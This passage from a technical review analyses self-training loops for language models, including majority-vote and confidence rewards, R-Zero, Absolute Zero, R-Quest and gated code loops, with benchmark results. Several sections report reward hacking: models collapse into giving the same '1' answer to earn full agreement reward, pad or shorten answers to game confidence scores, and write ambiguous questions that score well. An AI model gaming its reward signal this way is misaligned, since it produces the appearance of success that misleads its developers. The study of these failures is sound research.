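| 9 billion, CodeContests | 5.10 | 7.30 | 7.60 | 7.90 | not run |

On GSM8K, the first round produced two thirds of the smaller model's gain and more than 90% of the larger model's. Some of that first-round gain probably also came from better formatting, because the scoring required an exact match, including the layout of the answer. The later gains are small for a test of 500 questions, and the 9-billion-parameter model's last improvement, 0.1 points, equals half a question.

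Repetition still did better than a single large batch. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% after training once on 4,000 of its own correct solutions and 51.6% after training once on 6,000, but it reached 57.6% after four rounds with 2,000 solutions each. Together with the similar comparison by Singh and colleagues, this suggests that a few rounds help more than extra data from the base model, though only by two or three points in each case.

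One round of training on 6,000 solutions raised a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 78.6% to 91.5%. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models need fewer rounds. But they didn't run a second round, so the result doesn't show where the model's score would have levelled off.

rStar-Math was a much bigger effort. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it ran four rounds over 747,000 problems, using a tree search to find solutions and code to check them. A model with 7 billion weights reached 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME, a harder competition. This design addresses several causes of saturation. It has about 100 times as many questions as the MATH training set, the search can find solutions that ordinary sampling would miss, and the code checks should remove some of the faulty reasoning. The final scores don't show how much of the improvement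 came from these changes and how much from repeating the loop.

### Remedies

Removing wrong answers (pruning) has the most direct support. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 52.5% on GSM8K after training on 2,000 correct solutions and 45.1% after training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. With 6,000 unfiltered solutions it scored 44.6%, so more data didn't make up for the lack of filtering. Both unfiltered scores are above the base model's 41.9%, though Costello and colleagues describe them as a deterioration. The model may have improved because it can learn the answer format even from wrong solutions.

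Drawing more samples helps the model solve more of the hard questions. In the example with 1,000 questions, a model given 100 attempts per question instead of ten would answer 118 of the hard questions correctly at least once, instead of 15. It would also produce 32,000 correct answers to easy questions, so the method needs a limit on how many solutions to keep for each question. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten, and Costello and colleagues kept one. Extra attempts also helped in experiments by Chenruo Liu and colleagues.

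Sampling more answers also produces more that are correct by luck. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling with more randomness instead of giving hints, and consistently got worse models. On addition problems, the model's written working became nonsensical. Singh and colleagues sampled with about as much randomness and saw gains, but their models were far more capable. More samples probably help only when a right answer is good evidence of right reasoning.

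Another method, V-STaR, uses the wrong solutions in training a verifier alongside the model that writes the answers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that this improved test accuracy on mathematics and code by 4% to 17%. However, a question with no correct solutions still provides no example of how to solve it.

The last remedy is to average the trained model's weights with those of the original. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, ran three rounds on GSM8K and MATH with two small Qwen2.5 models and Llama-2-7B. Performance began to decline in the first or second round, both in the plain loop and in versions that mixed in or accumulated data from earlier rounds, which in theory limits the damage in unchecked loops. The training may have been too heavy. Yuan and colleagues trained on each round's data three times, at 20 times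 the learning rate that Costello and colleagues used for a single pass with Gemma. The models also differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that some early declines come from the training settings rather than from repetition.

Merging after each round gave the best results on GSM8K and MATH and mostly preserved other skills. On MathQA, a test outside the training data, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 62.5%. The first round of training lowered its score to 24.9%, and merging raised it to 57.3%. In the third round, the score was 12.8% before merging and 53.4% after.

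For the smallest model, merging sometimes undid an improvement. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 7.3% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, then 35.8% after the first round of training and 5.9% after merging. It could solve more than 30% of GSM8K, so its low starting score on the easier SVAMP problems was probably due to a formatting problem. If so, training fixed the problem and merging reintroduced it. These swings make it hard to tell how much the other score changes reflect reasoning ability.

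Merging limits how far the model can move from its original weights. Yuan and colleagues merged the original and newly trained weights in equal shares. If every round of training shifts the weights by the same amount d, the merged model is 0.5d from the original after one round, 0.75d after two and 0.875d after three, and never moves further than d. Without merging, it would be 3d away after three rounds. This limit matters little if the gains level off after a round or two, but it would hold back a loop whose later rounds could still improve the model.

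## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

Self-training doesn't need an answer key if the model judges its own answers. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, and the models' judgment stopped helping within a few rounds. Most later work uses reinforcement learning instead, which amounts to hundreds of very small rounds, called steps. In each step, the latest version of the model answers a few dozen questions several times each and scores its own answers.

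### Three ways to score an answer

The most common method is majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most frequent one. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that this method suits mathematics better than programming, because two correct programs can look different.

Confidence rewards score an answer using the probabilities the model assigned to tokens while writing it. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Others average over the tokens, using either the log-probability of each chosen token (trajectory-level entropy) or a measure of how concentrated the model's predictions were at each point (token-level entropy and self-certainty). A model can raise these scores without answering correctly. The product favours short answers. If each token has a probability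 of 99%, the product is 90% for a 10-token answer and 37% for a 100-token answer. An average instead rewards padding an answer with predictable repetition.

The third signal is written judgment, in which the model reads an answer and writes a grade or a verdict.

### How a vote entrenches a mistake

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and in eight attempts a model answers 15 four times, 12 three times and 20 once. The most common answer, 15, wins the vote, so each answer of 15 gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning commonly compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.5, so the four wrong answers of 15 score +0.5 and the other four answers, including all three correct ones, score −0.5. The update makes the model more likely to answer 15 and less likely to answer 12.

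He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive where this leads. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If the majority answer has probability p, each update pushes it towards

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. In other words, the target multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 and each update reaches its target, the probability of 15 rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The probability of 12 falls from 37.5% to 25%, 15%, 8% and 4%. At the start, a fresh set of eight attempts would have had about a one in four chance of giving 12 an outright win. After four updates the chance is less than one in 10,000. Had the first vote picked 12, the same process would have entrenched the right answer.

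He and colleagues checked this on four questions, training on one at a time with 1,024 attempts per vote. On each question, the answer that won the first vote rose from between 7 and 15% of the attempts to at least 98.5% after 50 steps, and it remained the winner throughout. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 questions with a confidence reward. When the model always chose the most likely token, its answer changed from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased its confidence in the answer it already gave.

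### Two forerunners that still used reference answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Weizhe Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write judgments of its own answers to general requests. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and about 1,600 grading examples based on human rankings. In each of two further rounds, the model graded several of its own answers to each prompt and was then trained to prefer the best to the worst. The three iterations usually reported include the initial fine-tuning. On a test where GPT-4 compares answers, the model's win rate rose from 10% to 15% and then 20%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and such judges tend to favour longer answers.

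SPIN, from Zixiang Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), trains a model to prefer a reference answer to its own answer to the same prompt. The method assumes that the reference is better, so the model never judges quality. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the references, it has nothing left to learn. The method was designed for human-written references, but the main experiment used 50,000 examples from UltraChat, whose answers were written by ChatGPT. Over four rounds, average scores rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with more than half of the gain in the first round.

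### Majority voting over hundreds of steps

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematics in its pretraining, on votes among 32 answers per question, and compared this with the same training on reference answers. They tested both on competition problems outside the training data.

With each of three training sets, training on answers chosen by vote raised accuracy to a peak of roughly double the base model's. With two of the sets, including MATH, that peak matched the one reached by training on true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the two methods improved accuracy at a similar rate until somewhere between 400 and 600 steps. Then the vote-trained model's accuracy collapsed, while the other model kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data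 also ended in a collapse.

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earned the full reward under the vote because all the answers to each question agreed. The failure is broader than entrenching individual mistakes, because the same habit earns the full reward on any question and is much easier to learn than mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that worked through a problem correctly and then gave its final answer as 0, matching its other attempts.

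One of the three remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training early, using a held-out 1% of DAPO with true answers to find when accuracy peaked. This worked well because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, but it needs true answers to about 170 questions. Another was to take all the votes from the base model before training and keep them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

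The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. These questions can be chosen without an answer key, by how often the base model's answers agree. Training on questions chosen this way prevented a collapse over three passes, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the whole set with true answers. But the self-assigned reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

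*Co-rewarding* proposes another remedy, in which the model's most common answer to a question is used to grade its answers to a reworded version, and vice versa. It reports stable training on two datasets where three other self-rewarding methods collapsed. But a model that answers 0 to both wordings would still get the full reward, so in principle the check may only delay collapse.

### Five signals and four settings

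He et al. tested whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, the two entropy rewards and the product of token probabilities. They varied four settings for each reward. The table gives the results for majority voting.

| Setting | Values | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Low values became unstable early; 1.2 lasted longer but had a lower peak |
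| Questions per weight update | 1 to 64 | With 1, collapse within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | off or on | Collapse about 40 steps later with the penalty |
| Answers per question | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 and 220 with 16; 8 or fewer lasted a full pass |

The second setting matters because each step collects answers to 64 questions. If the model updates its weights after every question, most of the updates rely on answers and votes from an outdated version of the model. The last row is more surprising, since more answers make a vote more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that more answers also push the model harder towards whichever answer wins.

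Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that these settings change when a collapse happens but do not prevent it.

Of the five rewards, the product of probabilities led to very short answers and the two entropy rewards led to repetition, while performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. The paper describes a rise and fall across all methods, but its appendix shows that performance with self-certainty stayed roughly flat under many settings. This stability may not be general, since *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-certainty collapsed in every setting tested.

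### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

In the majority-voting runs, the self-assigned reward kept rising after accuracy on the test problems began to fall. In an extreme case, He and colleagues collected answers to 1,024 questions once, fixed the votes, and updated the model 1,024 times on those same answers. The model's agreement with the votes reached 100%, and its accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. Fixing the votes had stabilised training for Shafayat and colleagues, but it did not help here, probably because the model never wrote new answers.

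Jin and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on programming with each of four confidence rewards. By step 100, its self-certainty had risen from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, depending on the reward, while its answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. With token-level entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy was down to 9.3% by step 200. Training on real test results gave 15.4% at step 100, with self-certainty almost unchanged at 24.5. A confidence reward could therefore compete with real tests for a few dozen steps, but using one would require knowing when to stop training.

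### When the signal helps

He et al. argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, so they help only when the model tends to be more confident in correct answers. Differences between models fit this account. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, stayed stable throughout. It is the second exception to the rise and fall. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, so size alone didn't prevent collapse.

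Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting improved only models with specialised mathematical pretraining. Llama-3.2-3B began to benefit after fine-tuning on 43,500 examples of worked reasoning, and benefited more when it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Self-judgment may therefore depend on outside data used to train the model before self-training began. Such training does not prevent collapse under every reward. The distilled model that was stable under majority voting in mathematics collapsed under confidence rewards in Jin and colleagues' programming experiments.

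Every question in a batch changes the same weights, so an account based on single questions is incomplete. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in batches of 64 or more, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. Wrong votes on different questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while correct labels pushed them in a shared direction. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

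So a wrong vote for 15 would do little harm in a large, varied batch. Errors that many questions share are more dangerous. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the expected direction of the update didn't change. When they instead reversed 20% by targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update's alignment with the true direction fell from 1 to 0.29. Always answering 1 is presumably a shared error too.

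Even with well-aligned updates, training on voted answers helped less than training on true answers. After 20 steps, it had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on a sample of MATH problems by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from raising single answers to the accuracy the base model could already reach by voting. Some of the gain probably also came from better formatting, since the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps of the run with true answers.

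Wilson and colleagues also report a less favourable result for fixed votes. At step 20, the base model's votes were almost as accurate as the current model's, but they produced 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. This can be reconciled with the results of Shafayat and colleagues, who measured accuracy over much longer runs, because smaller updates may reach a similar level later and reinforce bad habits less.

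### Predicting a collapse

He et al. propose measuring a model's starting quality by how long it trains before collapsing. Their Model Collapse Step is the first step at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards agree with the true ones. They chose settings to bring on a quick collapse, and the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The measure predicted those gains better than the difference between the base model's pass@256 and pass@1, and computing it took less than a fifth as many tokens as the ordinary training.

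Seven models are a small sample. He and colleagues define the measure by comparing self-assigned rewards with true ones, so it requires true answers, although they say it doesn't. It also requires running each model until it collapses, so it can help choose between models but can't warn of a collapse.

### Small question sets and easy checks

The best results for majority voting come from training on the test questions without their answers, which Zuo and colleagues (2025) call test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). TTRL seems to be stable because it uses few questions. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, training collapsed with 512 or more questions but not with 32 or 128. The results for 32 and 512 questions held across all three random seeds.

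The reward formula may explain this. Once all eight answers to a question agree, each reward equals the group's average, so the question no longer contributes to training. A model soon reaches that point on 32 questions, but with a large set it keeps reaching new questions on which its answers disagree. In one run, nearly all of the 32 initial votes were wrong, and accuracy on other competition problems still improved.

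TTRL can also raise a model's accuracy above that of its own votes. On a small set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a vote among 1,024 answers. After 100 passes of TTRL over the same problems, its single answers scored 68.1%. If training had only reinforced the first vote on each question, the score could not have risen above 50.8%, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

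He et al. conclude that the model can now solve a broader range of problems than before, but their comparison with the base model's majority vote doesn't establish that. A vote misses every problem on which the right answer is outvoted, so the base model may already have reached those answers. Testing the claim requires a comparison with the base model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. No one has made that comparison yet, so the gain may be amplification, in which the model more often gives right answers it could already reach.

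The practical benefit of test-time training over voting alone can also be modest. Shafayat and colleagues compared votes among 32 answers before and after the training and found limited gains. Accuracy levelled off quickly, and by the end the model gave a single answer to nearly every question. Further steps add almost nothing because of the same stability that makes the method safe.

Written judgment worked well in the Countdown puzzle, where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are much easier to check than to find, since checking takes only simple arithmetic. In experiments by He and colleagues, models judged their own solutions. The verdicts became less accurate for a time as the model learned to exploit them, then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just above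 60% to over 80%. The base version was less reliable and improved with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions.

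## Experiments in which the model also writes the questions

A model that writes its own questions need not run out of them, but nobody has worked out the answers or checked whether the questions make sense.

### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same base model and makes one the questioner and the other the solver. People supply a fixed prompt asking for a new competition-style mathematics problem, but no example questions or answers. Each round has four stages.

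1. The questioner writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. Five steps of reinforcement learning reward the questioner for questions that split the solver's answers.
2. The updated questioner writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
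4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, with a reward for each answer that matches the pseudo-label.

If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|.

This value is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven do, 0.2 when nine do and 0 when all ten do. The idea is that a solver learns most from questions with mixed results. Huang and colleagues cite a lower bound on how much the solver could still learn from a question. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is highest when p is one half.

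With this reward alone, the questioner could write the same successful question over and over. A repetition penalty therefore groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. For example, a question loses 0.2 if its group makes up 20% of the batch.

In the theory behind the reward, p is the chance of a correct answer, but here p measures only agreement among the solver's answers. An ambiguous question can split the answers just as well as a difficult one. Suppose the questioner writes a question about how many ways five people can sit around a round table. The answer is 24 if rotations count as the same seating and 120 if they don't. If the solver gives each answer about half of the time, the questioner earns nearly the full reward, the question passes the filter, and whichever answer wins the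 vote is treated as correct.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Weights | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The first round produced at least 84% of each model's best gain. The largest model kept improving the longest, but it also had the sharpest drop in the fourth round.

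When Huang and colleagues trained the solver on questions from an untrained questioner, they still got about two thirds of the full gain with an 8-billion-weight model and about a third with the 4-billion one. With a single model in both roles, the score peaked at 47.3 after one round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and the pseudo-labels were less accurate in every round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

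### Running code instead of taking a vote

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids voting by having the model write small Python programs. The same model writes the tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, such as a program that doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 and the output 7. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives the required output, or write the program from a description and some examples. In the last case, the program must also work on examples the solver hasn't seen.

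Python performs two checks that R-Zero leaves to the solver. It runs each task's program twice, and the task enters training only if both runs succeed and give the same output. It then checks the solver's answer. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle means that people wrote no training questions or answers. The loop still isn't closed, because the model gets outside feedback from the Python interpreter.

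The questioner's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. This reward is highest for tasks the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one solved half the time. Such a reward would be risky in R-Zero, where very low agreement often means the question is faulty.

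The method started from a single example program that returns its input, and it raised the average scores of three Qwen2.5 coding models on separate coding and mathematics tests. The model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, the one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

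Most of the gain was in mathematics, even though the self-training used only code. Some of it probably came from bringing out abilities the model already had. The method raised the general Qwen2.5-7B base model's mathematics average from 27.5 to 38.4, but the developer's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 37.0.

Training the questioner contributed little here. On the general 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues got an overall average of 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when they trained only the solver. Showing the questioner some of its earlier tasks and requiring it to write something different mattered more. Without those examples, the average fell to 43.8.

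### Longer runs

R-Zero's four rounds were too few to show whether its late drop was temporary. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the released R-Zero code for ten rounds on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The average on the seven mathematics tests rose from the base model's 46.17 to a peak of 49.10 in round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten.

Their peak score nearly matches the one in the original paper, but their score for the untrained model is 3.6 points higher. R-Zero's best gain is therefore 2.9 points by their measurements and 6.5 by the original ones. The two teams used different language models to grade the answers, which may explain part of the difference. The size of the early gain depends heavily on how the base model is scored.

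Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a similar loop for 15 rounds, also starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. At several points in the run, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 test problems.

| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
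| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

After round four, pass@1 and pass@8 both fell, so the later rounds did damage without any gain in reliability to offset it.

This run used Wang and colleagues' own basic version of the loop, although they introduce it as plain R-Zero. It used the MATH dataset and compared answers with true ones. Self-written questions have no answer key, so at least some of the questions presumably came from MATH. If the answers really were checked against true ones, wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the decline. The learning rate, which was ten times that in the original R-Zero experiments, may have contributed.

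Wang and colleagues report the same rise, plateau and decline in five other methods, including STaR and Absolute Zero. They ran all five with the verifier from their own method, which checks answers against the majority vote. The original Absolute Zero checks answers with Python instead, so it may not show the same decline.

### Wrong labels, invalid questions and repeated questions

The accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels falls over successive rounds. Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the labels matched GPT-4o's answers in the first round and 63% in the third. Agreement with answers from Google's Gemini was lower, at 71% in the first round, 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth.

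They doubt that wrong labels are the whole explanation, because the models did not all start to decline at the same level of label accuracy. In the third round, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points with 52% of its labels correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points with 49% correct.

They also concluded that the questions became harder, because the solver from round one scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third round's. But the score would also fall if a growing share of the questions were faulty, since an ambiguous question has no single right answer for GPT-4o to supply.

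Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. In a larger collection of invalid questions, the most common faults were contradictory conditions (29%), no solution (28%), ambiguity (24%) and missing information (14%).

The filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality, since very low agreement often indicates a badly posed question. The filter removes questions on which the answers scatter widely, but it also removes clear questions that the solver answers consistently and keeps faulty ones with two or three plausible readings. It still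 seems better than no filter, because R-Zero's scores fell when Huang and colleagues removed it.

To test whether invalid questions cause harm, Li and colleagues trained two solvers on 1,273 questions each. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, while in the other a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had repaired them, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The solvers did about equally well early on, but the one trained on the repaired questions finished at 49.9 and the other at 46.5, barely above the base model. This controlled comparison is much stronger evidence than two trends that coincide. However, GPT-5.6-Sol may also have improved the questions in other ways, so validity may not explain the whole difference.

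The questioner also increasingly wrote questions of the same few types. Questions of one type had the same mathematical set-up and asked for the same thing, with different wording or numbers. The five largest types grew from 17% of the training questions in round one to 69% in round five. In a sample of 200 questions that passed the filter in round five, the three most common types made up 59.5%.

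R-Zero's repetition penalty did not catch this because it groups questions by wording, which split the most common type into 22 groups. If a type makes up 30% of a batch and falls into a single group, each question of that type loses 0.3 of its reward. If the type is spread evenly over 22 groups, each question loses only about 0.014, so the penalty does almost nothing to discourage repeating the type.

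Invalid questions can't fully explain the solver's later decline. The share of valid questions recovered to 49% by round ten, but the solver's scores kept falling. By then, the solver's majority answer was right on only about 2% of the valid questions, so even when a question was valid, the solver nearly always trained on a wrong answer.

### Teaching the model to reject its own questions

Li and colleagues designed R-Quest to address both problems. Before the loop starts, they train the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is faulty. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection and -0.5 for rejecting a valid question.

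During the loop, the solver first judges each new question nine times. If most verdicts are "INVALID", the questioner gets a negative reward and the question can't enter training. Otherwise, the questioner can earn the usual reward for splitting the solver's answers, but only if the question differs from others in its batch. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others picked at random from the batch, and a single match cancels the reward. A question whose type makes up a share p of the batch passes this check with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for a 10% share and 6% for a 30% share.

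After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.92, 5.75 points above the base model and 17.32 above R-Zero. From round four onwards, between 94.5% and 97.5% of its questions were valid. The validity check mattered more for lasting gains than the novelty check. Scores collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined only slightly without the novelty check and stayed above the base model. Stricter novelty control, with 16 comparisons instead of eight, reduced repetition further but lowered scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter control also blocked harder versions of familiar questions, which the solver could still have learned from.

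These gains last, but they don't compound. The best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, and the next five raised it by only 0.28 points. Every round beat R-Zero's peak of 49.10, so at least half of the total gain came in the first round.

The loop also relied partly on labels from a stronger model. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the 1,943 questions used to train the solver before the loop, of which 802 were valid and came with reference answers. It generated no further feedback, but 10% of the solver's training data in every round came from this labelled set.

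This preparation raised the mathematics score by only 0.9 points, so R-Quest's advantage doesn't come mainly from copying the stronger model's answers. But without the outside labels, its solver might never have become useful for recognising faulty questions. On a separate set of labelled questions, R-Quest's solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones by round ten, while R-Zero's rejected between 10% and 26%, even when prompted to look for flaws.

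R-Quest's solver still often misjudges whether a question is valid. In round ten, its balanced accuracy on those questions (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid ones) was 73%, which implies that it wrongly rejected about 40% of the valid ones. These errors are tolerable when the questioner can write more questions, though they may make it less likely to write unusual but valid ones.

### Controlling which tasks enter training

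A filter determines which tasks the model trains on, and the reward determines what it learns from them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately, using a loop modelled on Absolute Zero in which one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs.

The strict filter, called a gate, admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, any readable proposal enters training. The solver's reward depends either on the true output or on agreement among 16 answers, where each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that match it. The questioner gets a higher reward when the solver does worse, judged by either the true output or the output the questioner claimed.

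They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program gives one whole number. The table shows final accuracy. The untrained model scored about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the artificial-language test.

| Solver's reward | Questioner judges by | Python, gate | Python, no gate | Small language, gate | Small language, no gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
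| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True output | Its own claim | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |
| Agreement | True output | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

With the gate, every combination improved on the untrained model, and rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. Without it, every Python run collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on the gate and that better rewards can't replace it.

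The collapse took two forms. When the reward depended on agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, it was earning almost the full reward with almost no correct answers. Bad tasks can earn the highest rewards under this scheme, because agreement is easiest to reach on tasks with no clear answer. When the reward depended on the true output, the training pool filled with programs whose output varies between runs or depends on how Python displays a number, and the reward stopped being a useful training signal.

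The small language is an exception to the general claim. With rewards for correct outputs, the runs without a gate didn't collapse, but their scores stayed close to the untrained model's and they learned less than the runs with a gate. Pu and colleagues explain the lack of collapse by saying that a language with no ambiguous outputs already serves the same function as the gate.

The result doesn't show that a model can safely reward its own agreement in a closed loop, because the gate runs each program and so provides an outside check even when the solver never sees the true output. R-Zero has no equivalent for mathematics questions written in words, and R-Quest has to train a substitute. The runs were also fairly short, at most 700 steps of eight questions each. Majority voting on given questions eventually collapsed in longer runs even though those questions were sound, so a strict gate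 may only delay collapse.

### When a better-informed questioner makes things worse

In the ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the solver collapsed sooner when the questioner used the true output than when it relied on its own claim. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that access to the true output leads the questioner to write clean, well-structured programs, which make it easiest for a solver to settle into giving the same answer every time.

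There may be a simpler explanation. A questioner that knows the true output gets the most reward when the solver is wrong. It therefore learns to write tasks that the solver mostly gets wrong, and rewarding agreement on those tasks strengthens the errors. Unlike the reward in Absolute Zero, this one is also highest for tasks that the solver never gets right.

The evidence for the paradox is weak because it rests on how quickly two runs collapsed, and both ended near zero. In the small language, training with the better-informed questioner ended with a higher score, 38% against 18%. With the gate in place, knowing the true output did no harm in either language.

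### Small leaks and a shortage of new tasks

Pu and colleagues also tested gates that let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check, using the version in which the solver's reward depends on agreement and the questioner relies on its own claims. When 5% of the failing programs got through, the gap between the solver's self-assigned reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but it fell to 0.4% when 40% did.

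This collapse did not show up in a broader average of several tests, which was 32.9% at a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict gate. Oddly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, though some of the difference may be chance.

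Even with the strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 while it reused old tasks. By the end, fewer than 1% of the questioner's proposals were entering the training pool. Looser gates didn't increase that share until the solver had collapsed, so Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the requirement that tasks match the solver's ability. They suggest occasionally supplying tasks from outside.

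### Measuring when the questions stop being new

If a loop is going to run out of new material, it would help to know when. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that needs no answer key. After each round, they train the small model Pythia-160M on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how hard it is for this model to predict the next round's text. The cost of a text is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens, and the information gain of round t is

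Cₜ = average cost of round t's texts − average cost of round t−1's texts,

where the small model has trained on round t−1. If that model captured the distribution of the earlier texts exactly, the gain would equal

D(Pₜ‖Pₜ₋₁) + H(Pₜ) − H(Pₜ₋₁).

Here D is the divergence between the two rounds' distributions, and the entropies H measure how varied each of them is.

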